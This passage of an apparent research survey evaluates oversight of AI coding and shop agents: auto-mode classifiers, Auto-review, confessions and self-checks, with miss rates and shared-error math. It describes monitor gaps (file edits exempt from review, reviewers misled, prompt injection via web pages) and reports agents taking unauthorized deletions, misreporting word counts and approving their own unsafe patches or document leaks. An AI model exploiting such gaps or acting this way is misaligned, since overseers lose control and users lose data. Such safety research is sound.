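|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The exemption for file edits accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. The test environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored objects in files inside the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list directly, and the classifier never received the call. The agent wasn't trying to evade review. Schneider warned of the same kind of gap in monitors.

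The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap from Anthropic's 17%. Permitted and forbidden targets had almost identical names, so telling them apart required information about who owned each one, which was in the tool results the classifier didn't receive. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacted to how broad a command was, since it often allowed commands that deleted one wrong branch but was more likely to stop those that deleted many. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and don't consider it a contradiction.

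The 81% false negative rate also doesn't represent everyday use, because one of the four task types, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the rate would be 64%. The researchers ran each request once. They used Claude Opus to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of these tasks. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks (29.7%) without review and 42 (32.8%) with it.

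### Comparison with human approval

If users approve almost everything, even a reviewer that misses many dangerous actions may be an improvement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have let through 6 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

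The study is good evidence that people who face many approval requests stop reading them. It is weaker evidence about R4. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is a command that the user seems to have approved. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and the article gives no false positive rate for either side. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

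Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Across these attacks and a set Anthropic never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether an upload's destination is public. These facts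 don't depend on the agent's account of the situation. Similarly, a shop could give its reviewer Ana's orders directly from the database, so the reviewer could tell which one contains the lamp.

The figures in this comparison are Anthropic's own, and it published them to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August.

### Codex Auto-review

In Codex, the decision to review depends on a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit within permitted folders and run local commands there without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when it needs to do something outside, such as contact a website:

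1. The agent requests approval for that one action.
2. The harness sends the request to a reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent with its own policy, along with a shortened record of the conversation. The record includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.
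3. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason.
4. After a denial, the harness instructs the agent to find a substantially safer method or ask the user, and not to reach the same result by a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact same action. The reviewer then checks the retry with the user's approval in its input, and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users approve that action.

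Auto-review's reviewer could find out which of Ana's orders contains the lamp, because it receives tool results and can look things up. But the agent's own updates and any hostile text in a web page can also influence it. The two products make opposite choices about the same evidence, and nobody has published a test of both on the same ambiguous requests.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three. In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This gives only an approximate false positive rate, because some users may have approved requests they shouldn't have.

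OpenAI reports that on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer approved 9.7% of the actions it should have denied. The post doesn't give the number of cases. The result doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's auto mode, which had a false negative rate of 17%, because Anthropic tested on real cases rather than synthetic ones.

Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so if the user asks the agent to delete one file in a permitted folder and it deletes ten, Auto-review doesn't intervene. A shop that copied the design would have to put every cancellation and refund outside the sandbox so that they are reviewed, and leave only harmless lookups inside. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee.

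R4 also covers actions that an attacker requests through a web page, since the user didn't ask for them. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts on each system. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had little left to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation before accepting that auto mode has solved the problem.

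### Which model reviews which

A separate reviewer can be the same model as the agent. When auto mode launched, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 and the agent could be either Sonnet 4.6 or the closely related Opus 4.6. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier and the agent were the same model, if Anthropic hadn't changed the classifier since launch. In April 2026, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, regardless of which OpenAI model was the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognizing the risks and the user's intentions.

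Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls the classifier "a second model", but neither Anthropic's August announcement nor OpenAI's documentation of Auto-review names the reviewing model, so users can't tell from these sources whether the agent and reviewer are currently the same model. This matters because related models may make the same mistakes.

### Confessions

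OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its own violations. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so training does not penalize the model for admitting a violation.

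In one example, a model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

Unlike the other forms, confessions rely on the assumption that training will reward honesty. OpenAI expects it to because a truthful account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the reward model. In one experiment that supports this, researchers trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers got worse even as the judge scored them higher, but its confessions, trained with the same judge, became more accurate.

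OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The false negative rate, which is the share of violations it didn't confess, also depends on how often it broke an instruction. That rate would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

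Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. For example, an agent that interpreted Ana's request as cancelling all three orders could honestly report that it did what she asked. The list of ambiguities is more likely to help, because the agent might note there that "it all" could have meant a single order, and a clerk could then call her.

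Confessions are better suited to violations the model has already identified in its reasoning, like the disguised access token in OpenAI's long-running tests. They don't prevent the action, though, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept.

### Training a model to verify its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions to mathematical problems. The model receives a problem and a solution it generated earlier, and outputs a verdict on whether the solution is correct. A program has already compared the solution with the reference answer, and training rewards the model when its verdict matches the program's result. Half the solutions in each training batch are correct and half are wrong, so the model can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

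The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 this way and compared them with copies trained only to solve problems. All of them then judged solutions by another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. This is the share of correct verdicts:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
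| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model equally better at checking its solutions. Results from the two smaller models in this test support that conclusion, but the largest model improved at checking almost as much when trained to solve problems as when trained to verify solutions. The advantage of training to verify may therefore shrink as models get larger, but they had no larger models to test this on.

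Training to verify also helped the models solve problems. On average over six benchmarks, models trained only to verify were about as accurate as those trained to solve. The largest model scored 38.4% when trained to verify and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the version trained to verify used about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's accuracy to 40.3%.

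In one experiment, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions of 1,545 problems and had each model continue from there. The model trained to verify reached the right answer considerably more often than the others. This test is closer to an agent's situation because an agent also has to notice that one of its earlier steps was wrong and correct it before it leads to more mistakes.

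It is unknown whether the gains carry over to agent actions, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether they extend even to planning. The main obstacle is obtaining labels. For R2, a program can label any number of refunds as permitted or forbidden, but that program could simply serve as the monitor. For R4, somebody has to decide what each customer asked for. Developers could avoid this by inventing the scenario, as Ji and colleagues did, so that they know from the start which orders a request covers. The model would then learn to recognize the kinds of ambiguity the developers had thought of.

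The choice of training problems is another limit. The model generates eight solutions to each problem, and if all eight are wrong, the researchers discard the problem because it is probably too hard to teach the model anything. The model therefore trains only on problems it can sometimes solve, which mostly teaches it to catch slips, errors it makes on some attempts but not on others. If, on all eight attempts, the shop's agent interpreted "cancel it all" as every open order, the same procedure would discard Ana's request.

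## Errors that agent and checker have in common

The shop's agent might cancel the wrong order because it got one digit of the order number wrong. A second call to the model probably won't repeat this slip, so a check should catch it. The agent might also cancel all three of Ana's orders because the model always takes "cancel it all" to mean every open order. This error is systematic, so in a second call the model will probably read her message the same way and approve the cancellations.

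The argument that self-checks are weakest against systematic errors has three premises:

1. Some errors come from what the model believes or how it reads a rule, so it makes them nearly every time the same kind of situation comes up.
2. Another call to the same model tends to produce the same belief or reading.
3. The check relies on that belief or reading to judge the action.

If all three hold, the check fails most often when the action was wrong. But the first is false for slips, by definition. The third is false for R2 if the checker adds up the refunds in the ledger, since the sum doesn't depend on how anyone reads the customer's message.

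### The arithmetic of shared errors

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all so that one version can make up for a fault in another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed what happens when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

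Their model also fits an agent and its check. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a call to the model misreads situation $x$. Assume that the acting call and the checking call have the same $\theta$, that chance affects them separately once the situation is fixed, and that a checking call that misreads the situation approves the wrong action. Both calls then fail in situation $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over all situations gives

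$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p = \mathbb{E}[\theta]$ is the overall chance that one call fails. If the failures were independent, the result would be just $p^2$. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. The more the difficulty varies, the less a second version helps, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains.

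Suppose the model always misreads 2% of the shop's situations and misreads the others 0.5% of the time. Then

$$p = 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.005 = 2.49\%,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = 0.02 \times 1^2 + 0.98 \times 0.005^2 \approx 2.00\%.$$

A single call misreads 2.49% of situations, so in 10,000 situations the agent acts wrongly in 249. The check approves about 200 of those actions, a false negative rate of about 80%. If the agent's and checker's errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.0249², or 0.062%, of situations. Wrong actions get past the check about 32 times as often.

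More checks by the same model barely help, because repeated checks can't catch errors in situations that the model always misreads. With two checks, the chance that the agent's call and both checks all fail is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^3]$, which is still 2.00%. It would be 0.0015% if the calls failed independently.

Developers could easily overlook this if they test the checker only on wrong actions they create by changing a digit in correct tool calls. Every test case is then a slip, and the checker catches 99.5% of them. In the shop, the same checker catches only about 20% of the agent's wrong actions.

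Real checkers need not have exactly the same $\theta$ as the agent. If $\varphi(x)$ is the chance that the check approves a wrong action in situation $x$, a wrong action gets through with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\varphi] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\varphi).$$

Suppose a stricter policy lets the reviewer block half the wrong actions in the difficult 2% of situations. About 1.0% of situations then end in an approved wrong action, which is half as many as before but still 27 times the rate expected if the agent and reviewer erred independently. The covariance can also be negative, if the checker is most reliable where the agent is least reliable. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the analysis to versions that teams develop with different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous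 failure less likely.

Programs written by coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two of 48 programs failed on the same input about 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

### Errors that survive a second attempt

The first premise is that models repeat some of their errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open-weight models on questions about medical images. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, they had the same model answer the question again in a fresh session, without seeing its first answer. The second answer was right in only 8% of cases. In 76% it repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and the rest were different or unresolved errors.

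Most of these errors therefore look systematic, though 76% may be an overestimate. Jin and colleagues ran some of their calls without random sampling, which makes a model repeat even those errors it would otherwise make only some of the time.

A checker's own errors can be just as persistent. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write 200 solutions, mostly proofs, to recent Olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. The study used only errors the models had made themselves, because errors inserted on purpose may not resemble natural ones.

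Pandit and colleagues compared 29 models as checkers of these proof steps. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did no better with a majority vote over as many as 16 short judgements than with a single one. Voting removes slips as long as most of the judgements are right, so slips can't have been the main problem. The researchers suggest that each proof step needs careful thought, which repeating a rushed judgement doesn't supply.

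### Accepting one's own errors

For the second premise, Jin and colleagues gave a fresh session of a model a medical image, a question and an answer that the same model had produced earlier, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for everyday images than for medical ones, so 71% is not a general estimate.

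A permissive checker would accept many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them. To distinguish permissiveness from shared errors, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge 20,394 wrong answers written by all six, without showing which model wrote each answer. Their analysis adjusted for how permissive each checker was and how convincing each author's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, these odds ratios would mean that it accepts between about 78% and 93% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

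The second premise predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that a shared belief is the cause. A model might also accept an answer because the wording resembles its own. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, which wording alone wouldn't explain. However, three of the six models showed no such increase, and Jin and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism.

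*Hard2Verify* is weaker evidence than it first appears that models tend to miss their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble finding errors in its own solutions than in other models', but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they may simply have been subtle. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch.

### Checks that add evidence

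The third premise is false if the check doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that went wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open-weight models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 70% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points.

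Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science, social science or everyday facts. A model can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original puzzle, which is much simpler than solving the puzzle. Checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. In the shop, checking R2 is like checking the Sudoku, and checking R4 is like checking the factual answer.

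When models judged their own answers, the gain was small on all nine sets. A self-check may therefore add little even when the task is easy to check.

Jin and colleagues tried to make a self-check rely on new evidence. Their method, MirageCheck, works on answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
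2. A fresh session answers that question from the image, without seeing either of the two answers.
3. The model receives this observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the one that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if this is the original answer.

The share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 73% to 39.5%. Some of that drop came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%.

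The shop could run a similar check by asking a fresh session which items Ana's message mentions, without showing it the proposed cancellations. The session would probably list only the lamp. Asking whether the cancellations are correct is more likely to make the model repeat its original reading.

Another of the team's experiments shows that these models have a weakness besides shared errors. Five of them judged claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of cases without help, 44% when told the region's true position on the irrelevant axis, and 57% when told its true position on the relevant one. Knowing the position on the relevant axis practically settles the question, so a competent checker should have scored close to 100%.

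### What agreement between agent and check is worth

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether an operator can treat a model as reliable because its second judgement usually agrees with its first. The tests covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had to produce something with a required property and then judge whether the result had it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then answered the new question. Models often failed to choose "none of the above".

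The models that were more consistent in this sense also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on an ordinary medical exam. The regression implies that the odds of repeating a mistake are about 12% higher for a model whose consistency score is 0.1 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The evidence is limited to a comparison of ten models. Within a single model, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it applied more consistently ($p = 0.66$). A model that tends to say yes would also look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. The results give operators a reason against choosing a reviewer because it agrees with the agent, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would make it less accurate.

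### Missing steps

This association with medical mistakes became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the twelve consistency tests, in which the model had to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge the explanation. They point out that the physicians' list contains similar failures, such as advice that is broadly right but omits when to seek urgent care.

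People also find omissions hard to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants a model's explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had introduced an error into others. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the sound ones. Models that did the same task also missed omissions more often than the other errors. Omissions were also the most common error in unedited explanations from six models.

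An omission is hard to find because no sentence in the text is wrong. In one *Hard2Verify* proof, Claude Sonnet 4 handled only some of the possible cases, and the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step because the part that was written looked right. A reviewer agent has the same difficulty when another agent promises a refund and never issues it. Agent-C's final check catches a missing call more easily because its rules list the calls a run must contain. A reviewer's policy could include a similar list. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that explicit criteria make models more accurate checkers.

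### Is checking easier than solving?

The argument would matter less if checking were much easier than solving, because a model could then catch many errors that it couldn't avoid making. Pandit and colleagues found some evidence that checking is easier. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right more often when judging their own proof steps than when writing them.

However, that comparison is an easy test to pass. A checker that approved every step would be right about the steps the solver got right, so its score would equal the solver's. A checker scores higher than the solver if it flags more wrong steps than correct ones. The result shows that the checks added information, but they could still have missed many errors.

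*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the opposite result. On multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, even though guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no verdict and only 25% on a question with four options. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise right. Problem difficulty may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. A model's checking score can easily exceed its solving score when it solves few problems, but when it solves nearly all of them, the checker has to be almost perfect to score higher.

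For an agent, a checker's false negative rate (the share of errors it misses) matters more than its average score over right and wrong answers. The scores published in *Hard2Verify* imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 20% of the wrong steps and Llama 3.3 70B missed about 90%.

### More reasoning and stronger models

Longer reasoning does help models check proofs. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 61 to 75 on a scale that penalizes a checker for being good only at accepting or only at rejecting. The smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71, and GPT-5 also improved. In terms of the formula, a longer call correctly judges some of the situations that a shorter call always misjudges.

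More reasoning doesn't always reduce false negatives. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the reasoning step increased them. A checker can work through a proof, but when it has to judge whether a user agreed to an action, longer reasoning can also lead it to accept weak evidence of consent.

Stronger models are better checkers overall. In *Hard2Verify*, the weaker models approved almost every step, while the best caught most errors. But Lu and colleagues found that when models checked themselves, the better problem solvers tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. Training the Qwen models to reason made them much better solvers, but it also increased false acceptance and reduced the gain from self-checking.

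One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain are ones the same model has already missed once. They may also come from harder problems, which would make them difficult for any checker to spot.

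The shop example shows how a model can improve while its self-check gets worse. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many slips but still misreads the same 2% of situations. Its error rate falls from 2.49% to 2.05%, while the false negative rate of its self-check rises from 80% to 98%. If the new model misread only 0.2% of situations, far fewer wrong actions would get through, but only because the agent made fewer errors. A stronger model can therefore be safer overall even if its self-check contributes less, so developers have to measure overall safety and the self-check's contribution separately.

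### Early results on self-correction

Two early papers made many researchers doubt that models could correct themselves at all. They were *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) and a 2024 paper on reasoning and planning by Stechly and colleagues. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) summarizes their shared finding that, without an external signal, models struggled to verify their own reasoning and often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them.

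That is no longer true of models in general. Samanta and colleagues had eight open-weight models reason in separate steps. After a wrong answer, the model identified the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. When a program used the reference answers to flag wrong solutions, this method produced gains of 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the models had to judge for themselves whether a solution was wrong, there was still a net gain, but a smaller one.

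The difference between the two conditions suggests that these models can often repair an error once they are told it exists. Noticing the error is harder, especially when the agent and checker share the misreading that caused it. If Ana's complaint about the cancellations reached the shop's agent, the agent could probably work out which orders to reinstate.

### From answers to actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answered questions, solved problems or judged explanations. None of these experiments measured how often a model approves its own wrong tool calls, and Lu and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work. The odds ratios from medical images can't be used to estimate a reviewer agent's false negative rate.

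A reviewer of medical answers has only the image that the first call misread, but a reviewer in the shop can query the database. It can find out who owns an order or how much the shop has refunded, regardless of what the agent believed. This helps it check R1 to R3, but helps much less with R4.

Errors can also do more damage in an agent because later steps build on earlier ones. Jin and colleagues simulated part of this by feeding each verdict back to the model over five rounds of self-correction. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the data set, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while 67% to 96% were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval.

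In the closest test on actions, by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's classifier may have missed unauthorized actions because it shared the agent's errors or because it didn't receive the tool results. To separate these causes, researchers could collect wrong actions from several models and have each model judge all of them, using the same evidence and without being told which model took each action, as Jin and colleagues did with answers.

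## How authorship and shared context bias a self-check

A model can approve a wrong action even when it is able to recognize the error. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to cancel Ana's three orders, and the harness prompts the model in the same conversation to rate the risk out of 10. The model rates it 2. When the harness gives the same model those messages and the proposal in a new session, the model rates the risk 8. The model judged the proposal more leniently when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

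Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model has this bias if it rates an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents the action as the model's own than when the model sees the same action in a neutral form.

### Bias, preference and ignorance

Several other failures also make a self-check too lenient, and each requires a different comparison to detect it:

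| Failure | Example in the shop | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The model calls its cancellations safe in its own conversation and risky in a new one | The same action, presented as the model's own and neutrally |
| Self-preference | The model prefers its own reply to Ana over a better one by another model | Texts by different authors, with quality taken into account |
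| Shared ignorance | The model always reads "cancel it all" as every open order, whoever proposes the cancellations | The model's own errors and other models' errors on the same question |
| Shared context | A summary wrongly states that Ana agreed | The same action, judged with and without the false statement |

Researchers have often mistaken a judge's difficulty with a question for a preference for its own answers. Earlier studies counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one from another model. But a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers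 an average 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When they reproduced four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Some self-preference remains even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program can verify, such as containing no commas. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code by unrelated models. Ignorance may contribute to that ratio, since GPT-5's code presumably fails on problems GPT-5 finds hard, but Pombal and colleagues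 report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty and the judge's quality. The effect varies between judges, and on the instruction-following tasks it was statistically significant for only two of the twelve.

### The same action in two places

Khullar and colleagues avoid these complications by keeping the action fixed. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code and computer-use tasks. In one coding task, the model repairs bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests. In another, comments planted in the code induce the model to write an insecure patch. The computer-use tasks include phishing emails and a simulated office where the model can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

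The model rates each action in one of three formats, which correspond to three of the self-checks described earlier:

- In the neutral format, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation, as in a fresh session.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier turn and the user then asks for a rating, as in a follow-up question.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and the rating in a single response, as in a same-turn critique.

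The researchers used AUROC to measure how well GPT-5's ratings separated its correct patches from its faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a patch that passes the tests higher than one that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in the neutral format, but about 8 and 11 in 100, respectively, in the two formats that presented the patches as its own.

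The bias was strongest for faulty patches, which the check was most needed to catch. Their ratings rose more than those of correct patches, and this lowered the AUROC. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order and the AUROC unchanged.

The effect on decisions can be large. In one setting, a model that had written an unsafe patch after following a planted comment was five times as likely to approve the patch when it was presented as the model's own. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

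Longer reasoning didn't remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its code and found no consistent improvement. In the earlier tests on proofs, more reasoning helped models find errors that a quick reading missed. In the security test, the model could already recognize the danger when the code was presented in the neutral format, so it had less to gain from more reasoning.

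The tasks were short, and the researchers didn't test runs with many turns or with compaction. In OpenAI's confessions, a model also reports on its own earlier answer. Training the model to confess honestly might counteract the bias, but these experiments don't test that.

### Telling a model who wrote the action

Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly in the previous-turn format, where the patch appears in the conversation as something the model has just written. Telling the model "you wrote this" did not have the same effect. When they showed models insecure patches in the neutral format and varied only the stated author, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

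*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of labels in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize. The models then rated these choices on a seven-point scale. Labelling a choice "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another language model raised its score by 0.43 points on average, regardless of its actual source. All ten models gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label.

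The two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of a ten-point scale. The judgements also differ, since the appeal of a story idea is a matter of taste, unlike the security of a patch. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

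Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A harness can therefore reduce this bias by not telling the reviewer who wrote a proposal. It is less clear whether falsely attributing the proposal to another model would help. Most models gave lower scores under that label, but story ideas have no correct ranking, so the experiment can't show whether the judges also became better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

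### Why tests on other models' actions overstate a self-check

Developers usually test a check on a fixed set of actions, often taken by another model or by people. This is convenient because they only have to label the actions once. But if a model is most lenient towards actions it has just produced, such a test misses much of the bias.

Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own. GPT-5 scored 0.92 and 0.89 on the same patches. This comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, so it can't isolate the bias alone. Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's code, and the ratings generally rose most when the author and judge were the same model.

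A developer who relies on the fixed collection may choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the shop tests its self-check on 100 wrong refunds by an older agent and blocks every refund that the model rates below 5 for correctness. The check catches 95, including 30 rated 3 or 4. If the model made 100 similar wrong refunds itself and rated each two points higher, those 30 would pass and the check would catch only 65.

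The gap varies by task. In the phishing scenarios, models showed the bias even though researchers had written the actions. When ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays, seven were harsher if the essay appeared as their own, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points. A test on material the agent didn't write can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong. To measure a self-check properly, developers need the agent's own recent actions, labels from another source, and the same prompt format as the deployed agent.

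### The self-correction blind spot

In the experiments above, the model gives a judgement when asked. An agent also needs to notice its mistakes while it works, without being asked. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. The model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer begins with that statement, it often ends its turn without correcting it.

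Let $P_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct answer after an error in the user's message, and $P_{\text{own}}$ the share after the same error in its own output. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

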